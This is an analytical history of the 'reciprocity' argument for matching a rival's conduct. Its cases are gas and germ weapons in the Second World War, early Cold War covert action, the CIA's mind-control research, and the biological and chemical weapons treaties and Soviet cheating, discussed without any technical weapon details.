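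Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's proposal to show how a taboo can give way when it conflicts with another duty. A commander who believed that gas would save his soldiers' lives had moral reasons both for and against using it. Many of those soldiers would have supported him. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a wartime survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. In 1944, 24 per cent of them favoured using gas first against Japan, which had already used it on the Chinese. Another 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation, which was roughly the position Roosevelt had announced. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less keen on using gas.

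### Three explanations

Fear of retaliation fits the broad pattern best. Italy and Japan used gas on opponents who could not retaliate with gas, but the main powers did not use it on one another. Japan's conduct is especially good evidence because its army gassed Chinese troops for years but almost entirely refrained from using gas against the Americans. Germany had strong reasons to use gas in June 1944, when the Allied armies were crowded onto a few beaches. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops there, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made his troops lose their foothold. But the Allies controlled the air by then, and Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal that sensible army officers had thought gas warfare insane because Allied bombers would have retaliated against German cities.

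Germans and Britons also feared having their cities bombed, but both governments still ordered the bombing of enemy cities. Price and Tannenwald ask why the threat of gas should have been a stronger restraint than the threat of incendiary bombs. They also point out that the United States did not use gas against Japan when, they say, it faced no threat of retaliation. This is somewhat overstated, because Japan still had gas and could have used more of it on the Chinese, and until May 1945 a gas war in the Pacific might have spread to Europe. But Japan could not have reached American cities with gas, and by 1945 it had far less ability to wage a gas war than the Americans did. Fear alone is a poor explanation for American restraint in the last months of the war.

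The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, accepts that fear of retaliation influenced the German armed forces. He also notes that many of Germany's latest chemical agents were not available in a usable form when the war began, and that early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials made gas less of a priority. More broadly, he argues that military organisations have a preferred way of fighting, and that gas suited neither the German nor the British approach. The German army wanted to move fast, but gas clogged supply lines and contaminated the ground ahead. British officers remembered chemists interfering and disliked technical weapons, and the air force wanted to use its money and bomb racks for explosives.

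He tests this by comparing gas with bombing in the same war. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in May 1940, and Germany, whose air force existed mainly to support the army, did not retaliate. When German bombers hit London in August, apparently by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin at once. For twenty years the British air force had believed in attacking enemy cities, and it had been pressing for permission to do so. Each government had restricted such bombing on condition that the other did too, but only Britain, whose air force wanted to escalate, treated an ambiguous incident as a reason to do so. Both governments ignored or hushed up incidents involving gas.

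In Legro's account, the generals were playing the assurance game described earlier. They preferred a war without gas to one in which only they used it, so they needed reassurance more than deterrence. This explains the planners' answer to Churchill very well, but Dill and Marshall were also generals, and both proposed gas when they were desperate or facing heavy losses. By 1944 the German army was defending fixed positions and no longer had much use for a doctrine of rapid advance. Schmidt argues that historians have underestimated how close the Allies came to launching large-scale gas attacks. The military's dislike of gas made its use less likely, but that dislike could have changed quickly, as it did in 1915.

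Richard Price proposed the third explanation, a moral taboo, in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995). High explosive killed far more people than gas in the First World War, and troops can protect themselves against gas better than against most weapons, so the special stigma of gas needs explaining. Price and Tannenwald trace part of it to an unintended effect of lobbying in the 1920s. Chemical companies wanted tariffs and the chemical warfare departments wanted to avoid being closed, so both exaggerated what gas could do. Opponents of gas repeated the exaggerations, and the public began to demand a ban. The treaties and the stigma then discouraged armies from making gas an ordinary weapon, which is partly why they were so badly prepared for gas warfare in 1939. On this view, the military reluctance that Legro described came partly from the taboo.

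A moral taboo is a plausible explanation for restraint by Britain and the United States, where Dill's general and Roosevelt both objected to gas on principle. It is much less plausible for Germany, which murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps but did not use it on the battlefield. A taboo might still have shaped what German officers thought of as normal warfare, but moral scruple cannot have held Hitler back. The exception for "uncivilised" opponents also shows how narrow the taboo was. Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar compared norms and deterrence statistically and found that norms better explain the decline of gas warfare between states. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply in the same journal, objects that problems with their data and analysis may undermine the result.

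Fear of retaliation therefore probably did most to restrain Germany and Japan, while the stigma of gas and the generals' dislike of it mattered more to American restraint in 1945 and to the readiness on all sides to overlook accidents. Holding a stockpile for retaliation, the modest version of the reciprocity argument, had a good record in the war, although mustard gas held for that purpose killed people at Bari. The chemists had told the Senate that any effective weapon will be used, but this turned out to be wrong between countries that could both retaliate.

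### Germ weapons

Fear that the enemy might already have biological weapons led the Allies to build their own. In 1934 the British journalist Wickham Steed published documents purporting to show German agents testing the spread of bacteria in the Paris Métro and the London Underground. Their authenticity was doubtful, but the fear had some basis, since German saboteurs had infected horses and mules with disease during the First World War. A British government committee considered the subject in 1936, and in 1940 a small team at Porton Down, the chemical warfare establishment, began work on biological weapons.

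In 1942 a British team exploded anthrax bombs among tethered sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that then stayed closed for almost half a century. By 1943 Britain had made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax, to drop on German pastures if Germany used germs first. The United States began its own programme in 1942, and in March 1944 Britain ordered 500,000 anthrax bombs from it. The planners who answered Churchill that July did not expect enough anthrax for a sustained attack before the middle of 1945. The war ended before the American factory had filled any bombs with anthrax.

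The Allies badly overestimated the threat from German biological weapons. Early in 1944 they feared that flying bombs might carry botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and prepared more than a million doses of vaccine for the troops who were to land in France. The flying bombs carried ordinary explosives. Hitler had forbidden research on using germs to attack, and although some officials pursued small projects anyway, Allied investigators who searched Germany in 1945 found no usable weapon. German interest had revived partly because in 1940 the army captured evidence of a French programme.

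| | What the Allies feared or heard | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | An advanced programme, perhaps with toxin in flying bombs | Small projects and no usable weapon |
| Japan | Chinese reports of plague attacks, which many officials doubted | A large programme that had already attacked Chinese towns |

Japan did have a biological weapons programme, but the Allies paid less attention to it. Its best-known part, Unit 731, worked near Harbin in occupied Manchuria under an army doctor, Ishii Shirō. By several accounts, Ishii had argued that a weapon must be worth having if the great powers had bothered to ban it. His unit killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941, and China, like Ethiopia before it, could not retaliate.

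The Allies were wrong about the German germ weapons that had prompted their own programmes, although Japan did have such weapons. British and American leaders could not have known this for certain at the time, and a small stock for retaliation was a defensible precaution against a secret German weapon. But the work continued after investigators found little in Germany. American officials gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their data, and the United States went on developing germ weapons until President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969.

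## Covert action in the early Cold War

According to State Department historians, the officials who broke up the US wartime intelligence service in 1945 wanted to keep its spies but quickly disbanded its units for propaganda and for helping resistance movements. In September 1947 the lawyer for the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that Congress had not meant the agency to do such work. Nine months later the government ordered the CIA to do it in peacetime, on the ground that the Soviet Union was already doing so.

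Covert action is the use of secret operations to influence events abroad while hiding the sponsoring government's role. It is a hard case for the reciprocity argument because both sides tried to conceal the facts the argument depends on.

### NSC 10/2

In December 1947 the National Security Council, where the president's chief advisers on foreign and military policy meet, told the CIA to run secret psychological operations "to counteract Soviet and Soviet-inspired activities". On 18 June 1948 the council replaced that order with a much broader directive, NSC 10/2, which the CIA (1994) later published. In its opening sentence, the council cited "the vicious covert activities of the USSR, its satellite countries and Communist groups" and concluded that open American activities abroad "must be supplemented by covert operations".

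The Council gave no example of what the Soviet Union had done. It then listed what the CIA could do in return: propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition, and help for guerrillas and underground resistance movements. If anyone uncovered the operations, the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for them.

The factual claim was broadly true. Moscow guided and paid foreign communist parties, and communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. However, one general clause about Soviet "covert activities" was used to justify a whole list of American operations, and not all of them matched Soviet practice. Secretly funding an anti-communist party in Western Europe was a fair match, but arming guerrillas inside the Soviet Union was not, since Moscow had spies in the United States and no guerrillas there.

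Accounts differ on how much Soviet conduct influenced the decision. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* gives the usual explanation, that President Harry Truman's administration was worried about Soviet "psychological warfare". The historian Sarah-Jane Corke argues in *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare* that NSC 10/2 owed more to George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, than to any foreign event. Kennan distrusted the head of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, and wanted to take control of covert operations away from him. Corke points out that the Soviet blockade of Berlin, often given as a cause, began several days after the Council had approved the directive.

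Her evidence is stronger on who would run the operations than on why there were any, and she accepts that the crisis in Italy forced the government to face the question in late 1947. Nobody in the departments she describes objected in principle to going on the offensive. Soviet conduct probably explains that agreement, while the rivalry in Washington explains much of the operations' timing and form. Still, Kennan's behaviour fits badly with the word "must", because he told his superiors that if the State Department could not control political warfare, it would be better to give up the idea for the time being.

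The years from 1945 to 1947 offer a rough test of the prediction that the Soviet Union would continue covert action whatever the United States did. The United States took almost no covert action in those years, although Callanan (1999), in *The Evolution of the CIA's Covert Action Mission, 1947-1963*, finds that intelligence officers had started a few small political operations before anyone authorised them. Soviet agents meanwhile helped communists take over the police ministries of eastern Europe, which fits the prediction fairly well. But Stalin could not have known how little the Americans were doing in secret, and he was also reacting to what they did openly. The historian Scott Parrish, working from Soviet archives, has argued that the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, persuaded Stalin to tighten his hold on the east and turn the western communist parties against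 their governments.

The new office grew quickly. A history written for the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that led to limits on covert action, counted 302 staff in 1949 and 2,812 in 1952, plus more than 3,000 people on contract overseas. The annual budget rose from $4.7 million to $82 million. Kennan had promised to be personally accountable for political guidance, but his weekly talks with the office's head, Frank Wisner, were very general. Tom Braden, who worked for the CIA in those years, later said the office had been able to "run wild".

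### The Jackson and Doolittle reports

President Dwight Eisenhower ordered a review as soon as he took office in January 1953. The resulting *Report to the President* (1953), by the President's Committee on International Information Activities, is usually called the Jackson report after the committee's chairman, William H. Jackson, a former deputy director of the CIA. It started from the premise that the Soviet rulers were seeking world domination. The members admitted in their covering letter that they had not tried to reach independent judgements on many such matters and had relied on expert testimony and official papers.

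The committee mentioned three theories of what drove Soviet policy: communist ideology, an old Russian sense of mission, and a feeling of insecurity as long as any centre of power lay outside Soviet control. It thought that which theory was right made little difference to policy. This is doubtful, because if the third was correct, American attempts to subvert the Soviet system would confirm the fear behind Soviet policy, as in the security dilemma that Jervis described. The committee also warned that if Stalin's successors relaxed tensions, they might only be changing tactics. It may have been right, but a government that interprets every friendly move as a tactic will find it very hard to discover that its premise is false.

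The Jackson Committee described Soviet methods in much more detail than NSC 10/2 had. Moscow used foreign communist parties, "front" organisations that hid their communist control, and agents inside other governments. The committee judged that American operations against the Soviet system "must be considered unsuccessful to date". Only 24 Soviet citizens had defected to the Americans in West Germany in almost two years, nearly all for personal reasons and not because anyone had induced them to. The committee advised against supporting supposed resistance groups without good evidence that they existed and that Soviet security did not control them. In December 1952 Polish radio had revealed that the security police were running WiN, an underground movement that the CIA had been supplying.

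The report also contains two good arguments against copying a rival. A police state is harder to subvert than a free society, so the same methods achieve less for the United States. Exposure also does the United States more harm, because its position abroad depended on other countries' "voluntary association" with it, whereas communists openly accepted subversion as a method. The committee did not conclude that the CIA should stop, but it recommended a thorough review of the agency's operations in friendly countries and wanted allied governments to take over, or at least approve, more of them.

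A year later Eisenhower asked for another review, from a panel under General James Doolittle, who had led the first American air raid on Tokyo. In his letter, Eisenhower had already called covert operations essential because international communism was "aggressively pressing its world-wide subversive program". The panel agreed in much stronger language. *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency* (Doolittle, Franke and colleagues, 30 September 1954) said that the United States faced an implacable enemy and that "there are no rules in such a game". It said Americans would have to reconsider their ideas of fair play and learn to subvert, sabotage and destroy their enemies by "more effective methods than those used against us". The panel called this philosophy "fundamentally repugnant" but thought the public might have to be taught to support it.

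A government that retaliates in kind goes only as far as its rival has gone, but one that aims to be "more ruthless" than its enemy has no such limit. If both sides adopt that aim, each must answer the other's steps with larger ones.

The introduction gives no examples of the methods "used against us". In it, the panel admitted that usable information about the Soviet Union was "far short of our needs" and that agents sent across the border had learned almost nothing. The panel could have known about Soviet ruthlessness without those agents, since Stalin's purges and the show trials in eastern Europe were public. But it was certain about Soviet intentions, the subject on which its sources were poorest. Most of its recommendations were about better recruits, tighter security and closer control of spending.

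By then the CIA had helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, so Doolittle and colleagues were justifying a practice already well under way. *The Dulles Era, 1953-1961*, part of the Senate history, describes the two men who lost power as "allegedly communist-associated". Callanan classes such operations as preventive, because they were meant to keep Moscow from gaining influence in countries that belonged to neither side. The argument had moved from "they already do it" to "they soon will", which is much harder to check. In December 1955 the National Security Council (1955) issued a new directive that repeated the phrase "vicious covert activities" and added Communist China to the list of offenders.

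### Italy in 1948

Before Italy's national election in April 1948, American officials feared that an alliance of Communists and Socialists would win. The election is the period's best case for the reciprocity argument, because the Soviet Union really was paying one side.

How much Moscow paid the Italian Communist Party is disputed. According to the historians Elena Aga-Rossi and Victor Zaslavsky, Soviet records show that Stalin agreed to give the party $600,000 after one of its leaders, Pietro Secchia, visited Moscow in December 1947. That figure covers only a single payment. F. Mark Wyatt, a CIA officer, later spoke of estimates of $8 million to $10 million a month, but he had taken part in the American campaign and was an interested party. Moscow outspent Washington if Wyatt's figure is right, but Washington spent many times more if the $600,000 was most of the Soviet money.

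Corke puts American spending at between $10 million and $20 million. The CIA passed money to front organisations and political parties and bribed officials. Much of the campaign was open. Frank Sinatra, Bing Crosby and other celebrities appealed to Italians over American radio, and broadcasts warned that American aid could end if the Communists won. The Catholic Church joined in, and Pope Pius XII threatened to refuse absolution to anyone who planned to vote Communist.

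The Christian Democrats won 48.5 per cent of the vote, against about 31 per cent for the left. With a lead of more than 17 points, they would probably have won without the secret money, though officials in Washington believed their operation had worked. The threat to withdraw aid may have mattered more, and it did not need to be secret. But officials could not have known the margin in advance, and a communist victory would have been very hard to reverse.

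Moscow went on subsidising the Italian Communists for decades, and the CIA went on paying their opponents. In 1953 the Jackson Committee reported that such support had generally succeeded, though not in that year's Italian election. It also said that senior party officials absorbed much of the money, that parties found it hard to hide that they were spending more than they had, and that when the CIA paid several parties, they used some of the money to fight one another.

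### The search for mind control

The Soviet technique that the CIA most wanted to match, mind control, turned out not to exist. In February 1949 a Hungarian cardinal, József Mindszenty, seemed dazed at his trial as he confessed to crimes he had plainly not committed. During the Korean War, captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs. Some officials suspected that the communists had learned to control minds with drugs or hypnosis, and the word "brainwashing" came into use.

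The CIA began its own research in 1950. In April 1953 its director, Allen Dulles, approved the best-known programme, MKULTRA, which eventually included 149 projects on drugs, hypnosis and other ways of influencing behaviour. Officials wanted not only to protect their own agents from the supposed technique but also to use it.

Some of the intelligence behind this was badly wrong. The journalist John Marks, who obtained many of the surviving files, describes a 1953 report that the Swiss company Sandoz had ten kilograms of LSD for sale, enough for about 100 million doses. The CIA decided to buy it all before the Soviet Union could. Sandoz then told CIA officers that it had made only about 40 grams since discovering the drug. An American military attaché had apparently confused milligrams with kilograms.

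Dulles also asked two doctors at Cornell University, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, to find out what communist interrogators did. They used CIA files and interviewed former prisoners and former members of communist security services. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956), the published version of their study, describes how police isolated prisoners, kept them cold, hungry and short of sleep, made them stand for hours, and questioned them repeatedly until they signed confessions. Chinese interrogators relied more on pressure from cellmates and tried harder to change prisoners' beliefs. Hinkle and Wolff found that these methods had grown out of ordinary police practice, not secret science, and that neither drugs nor psychologists played a significant part.

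Officials in 1950 could not have known this. Prisoners' absurd confessions needed explaining, and it was a sensible precaution to study how they were obtained. But it was not sensible to experiment on people without their consent, and the experiments began before the study was finished. According to *The Dulles Era*, CIA officers drugged people without their knowledge, with no medical screening and no trained medical staff present. At least one person died. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell from a New York hotel window in November 1953, nine days after CIA officers secretly put LSD in his drink.

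The experiments continued after Hinkle and Wolff reported. In the winter of 1963–64 Richard Helms, then head of the CIA's secret operations, defended testing drugs on unwitting people, arguing in part that without such tests the agency would be less able to keep up with Soviet advances. A few months later he told the commission investigating President John F. Kennedy's assassination that Soviet research on such drugs had consistently lagged about five years behind Western research.

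| | Italy, 1948 | Mind control |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the rival | Moscow was funding one side in the election | Communists could control minds with drugs or hypnosis |
| Was it true? | Yes, though the amount is disputed | No |
| American decision | Fund the other side and campaign openly | Test drugs, often on people who did not know |
| What came next | Both powers went on paying | The tests outlasted the study that refuted the claim |

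### Counting interventions

Single cases cannot show how often the United States and the Soviet Union were responding to each other. Two political scientists have tried to count their operations. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts between 1947 and 1989 to replace another country's effective political leadership, including by changing its institutions. About four in ten of the covert attempts brought a US-backed government to power.

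In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Dov Levin counted 117 interventions in foreign elections from 1946 to 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. He included only cases in which a government deliberately acted to help or hurt one side in a particular national election, in a way that could carry significant costs. The two powers intervened in about one in nine of the competitive national elections in the period, and almost two thirds of the interventions were covert. On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points, and open interventions had a larger effect than covert ones.

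Levin counted 36 Soviet interventions, so at most 36 of the American ones can have been replies to Soviet meddling in the same election, and at least 45 others had no Soviet counterpart. Levin also found that the two powers rarely intervened in the same election, so Italy in 1948 was unusual.

The Soviet total is probably too low, however. Moscow's archives are less open than Washington's, and a yearly subsidy to a communist party might not count as an action aimed at a particular election. Many American officials would have said they were responding to that kind of support.

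O'Rourke's data cannot settle the matter because they include no Soviet operations, but her explanation of the American ones is more helpful. She divides them into three kinds. Offensive operations targeted an existing rival or its allies, preventive operations targeted a government that might become a threat, and hegemonic operations were meant to keep the United States dominant in a region, above all in Latin America. Soviet conduct explains many offensive operations well but hegemonic ones much less well, since the United States had been removing governments in Central America and the Caribbean long before the Cold War.

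In later work Levin argued that great powers intervened in elections when they feared that one party would seriously damage their interests and another party was willing to accept their help. Both conditions are local, which suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union mostly acted for separate reasons, in different places. The rivalry still mattered, because a party with ties to Moscow looked far more dangerous to Washington than it would have without them. But in most cases the Americans were reacting to what a local party might do in office, and a Soviet promise to stop meddling in elections would not have removed that fear.

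### Soviet pilots in Korea

Austin Carson shows in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments sometimes helped to hide their adversaries' secret operations. If there had been "no rules in such a game", each side should have exposed the other's operations whenever it could. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea in jets with Chinese or North Korean markings. They were ordered to speak Korean on the radio and to stay away from the sea and the front line, where the Americans might capture a downed pilot. In combat the pilots soon went back to Russian, and American listeners heard them, but the US government helped keep the secret.

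Washington therefore had proof that Soviet forces were killing Americans, and it kept quiet. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as the State Department's chief planner, later explained that if the public had known, it would have expected the government to respond, which risked a much larger war with the Soviet Union. Carson argues that the secrecy served both governments because it hid the pilots from the American public and from other countries, while each government knew roughly what the other was doing.

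No treaty required these limits, and nobody negotiated them. Each side could see whether the other was keeping to them, because American pilots met Soviet jets almost daily and Soviet officials could read American newspapers. The generals of the Second World War had been similarly willing to overlook small incidents involving gas. The limits did not end the covert fighting in Korea, which Soviet pilots continued until the armistice in July 1953. Both governments' silence kept the war from spreading, but it also meant that neither had to defend what it was doing.

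## Giving up biological and chemical weapons, from 1969 to today

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not make either step conditional on what the Soviet Union did. He was more cautious about chemical weapons, renewing the American promise not to use lethal ones first but keeping a large stockpile for retaliation.

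The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspections, while the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons lets foreign inspectors into arsenals and factories. Governments have cheated on both, which makes it possible to compare a ban with inspections to one without them.

### Why Nixon did not wait for Moscow

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just when 25 years of work had produced results. But military planners had little use for those results. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their effects depend on the weather, and an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own side. A nuclear power did not need them for deterrence either. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

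The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. On this view, the American programme gave others a reason to start their own, so ending it could make the United States safer even if the Soviet Union did not follow.

Nixon also had political reasons. In March 1968 an army test of nerve agent in Utah had killed thousands of sheep, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons let him answer some of the critics and still keep the tear gas and herbicides. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told officials to review the remaining research every year, which provided a modest check on whether the government was keeping its word.

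In the assurance game described earlier, a nuclear power that gives up germ weapons alone loses very little, so S is almost as high as P. If P is 2 and S is 1.9, with the other numbers as before, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. Restraint is then the better choice even if the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of holding back. A country without nuclear weapons would probably lose more by giving up germ weapons alone, so it would need a higher chance of restraint by its rival.

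### A treaty without inspections

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons, and in 1969 it proposed a treaty against them. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty but changed its mind in 1971 and settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Others say the draft contained only a procedure for investigating complaints, not regular inspections.

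Moscow had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. American officials doubted that inspectors could find much anyway, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow anthrax in the same vessels. Since the United States had already given up its biological weapons, a treaty without inspections seemed better than no treaty. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections after six years of talks, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

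### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion, according to Leitenberg. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, which operated under civilian cover. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents as weapons. They were using genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics and escape detection, although the weapons in stock still contained ordinary strains.

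In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes the program's expansion mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for molecular biology, where his country was far behind. He supposedly remarked that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, had to win over officers who thought germ weapons were pointless now that the Soviet Union had so many nuclear weapons.

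Nixon had reached the same judgement as those officers, so the American renunciation may well have helped their case. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had lied and had moved their programme into universities and companies. Zilinskas's reconstruction of this debate among the generals is informed guesswork, because the Soviet records of the decision are still secret and the scientists he interviewed were too junior to have seen them.

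### "The Americans are still doing it"

The evidence is better for what Soviet scientists were told later. All the scientists from the programme's secret laboratories whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the American laboratories that were being converted to cancer research and complained that the visit was superficial.

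American publications added to Soviet suspicions. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article on "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm only certain populations. In the Soviet Union an article like that would have needed official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed this one had it too. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence agencies never managed to locate an American offensive programme after 1971, so their heads probably knew there wasn't one.

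From 1965 the FBI and the army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) identified the agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by mid-year.

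American officials had therefore spent more than a year supplying the Soviet Union with false evidence for its own version of the reciprocity argument. It is uncertain whether this affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Leitenberg, after interviewing former Soviet officials, concludes that it did not. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book he wrote with Zilinskas, allows that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. The party documents that Leitenberg cites never mention the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The false messages arrived in the years when Soviet leaders were deciding, but Ovchinnikov wanted his laboratories and Smirnov wanted his weapons whatever the Americans did. The deception probably made the expansion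 easier to defend without being the reason for it.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US officials were suspicious, but several Western scientists, including Meselson, thought the explanation plausible. In 1994 he and his colleagues published a study showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

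The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989 (Zilinskas says March). *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers showing how Soviet officials reacted. In December they decided to keep to the story about natural causes. In January the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the country's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down.

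On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for a meeting that August still included the line "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders or officials pressed Moscow to close the programme, without success. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it.

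The side that had given up its biological weapons needed more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect to get solid proof that the Soviet Union was cheating, an extreme case of detection lag. Even then, the Soviet Union faced few consequences, because Western governments wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification and arms control and so kept their protests quiet.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That year a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, reached the United States. He later described in *Biohazard* a network of more than forty sites, involving the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Yeltsin left the generals who had run the programme in their jobs. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories, but negotiations over access had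 broken down by 1996. Western aid programmes gained access to the former civilian sites and helped turn them to peaceful work. In 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials have gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

### What the cheating cost

The Soviet Union never used these weapons against the United States, and its bombers could not have carried them to any American state except Alaska. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. Using the weapons in a war with either could have had terrible consequences. American intelligence on the programme was poor in the 1970s, so Western armies had little idea which vaccines or drugs they would need.

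But an American germ arsenal would not have removed that danger. The Convention allows the masks, vaccines and detectors that soldiers need against anthrax, and the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Matching the Soviet Union had not stopped the Soviet programme before, since both countries had worked on germ weapons from 1942 to 1969. The United States lost very little by renouncing them. Trusting the treaty too much was more dangerous, because it could have left soldiers unprotected.

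American openness slightly helped the Soviet weapons program. Soviet designers appear to have copied a germ-spreading bomblet from declassified American reports, and much Soviet research after 1972 followed lines of work that the Americans had begun before they ended their own program.

The cheating did the Soviet Union more measurable harm. People died at Sverdlovsk, the state spent heavily on weapons it never used, and Western officials had good reason to distrust its later promises.

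### Chemical weapons from 1969 to 1987

The United States made no lethal chemical weapons between 1969 and 1987, but it kept roughly 28,000 tonnes of mustard and nerve agents. American officials were also looking for a way to check that countries were obeying a ban. The U.S. State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* include an early study of "national supervisory committees", which each country would use to monitor its own industry. A government that wanted to cheat could easily have controlled its committee.

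By the late 1970s senior American officials believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in chemical weapons and would probably use gas in a war with NATO, even a war without nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks they had fallen for Soviet deception. General Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet strategist, told American researchers after the Cold War that the Soviet Union had matched American chemical weapons, kept thousands of tons and meant to use them only in retaliation. As a former Soviet general he had an interest in saying so, but his account fits the small part that gas appears to have played in Soviet military doctrine. If he was right, each side held a stockpile to deter the other and thought the other was planning to attack.

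In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a "yellow rain" that made people ill and killed some, and American laboratories had reported toxins in a few samples. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave the nest in large groups to defecate. Laboratories elsewhere mostly found no toxins. The physical evidence is too weak to support so serious an accusation, but the American government never withdrew it, and some researchers still defend it because bees don't explain everything the refugees reported.

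The charge did help the Reagan administration argue for new weapons called "binary" shells, which hold two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight to form sarin. Congress refused to fund them for several years before agreeing. Production began in Arkansas in December 1987, eight months after Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons.

American officials had reason to doubt him, because Soviet chemists were secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the work in the early 1990s. Russia prosecuted him, and the prime minister signed a secret, retroactive decree that made his disclosures a crime.

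### Iran under Iraqi gas attack

While the two superpowers argued about stockpiles, Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas from 1983 and with the nerve agent tabun from 1984. In March 1984, experts sent by the UN secretary-general confirmed that both had been used. Iraq belonged to the Geneva Protocol, but the Security Council did not name it as the offender until 1986 and never imposed sanctions over its use of gas. The United States, which feared an Iranian victory, gave Iraq intelligence. Gas injured tens of thousands of Iranians during the war. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, with gas and killed up to 5,000 people.

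Iran began a chemical weapons programme during its war with Iraq, although people often describe it as having suffered gas attacks and refused to respond in kind. Its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, is said to have considered such weapons contrary to Islam. In 1998 Iran told international inspectors that it had developed the ability to make them late in the war and had given it up after the 1988 ceasefire. It declared former production facilities but no stockpile. In 2018 the United States accused it of hiding a wartime transfer of chemical munitions to Libya.

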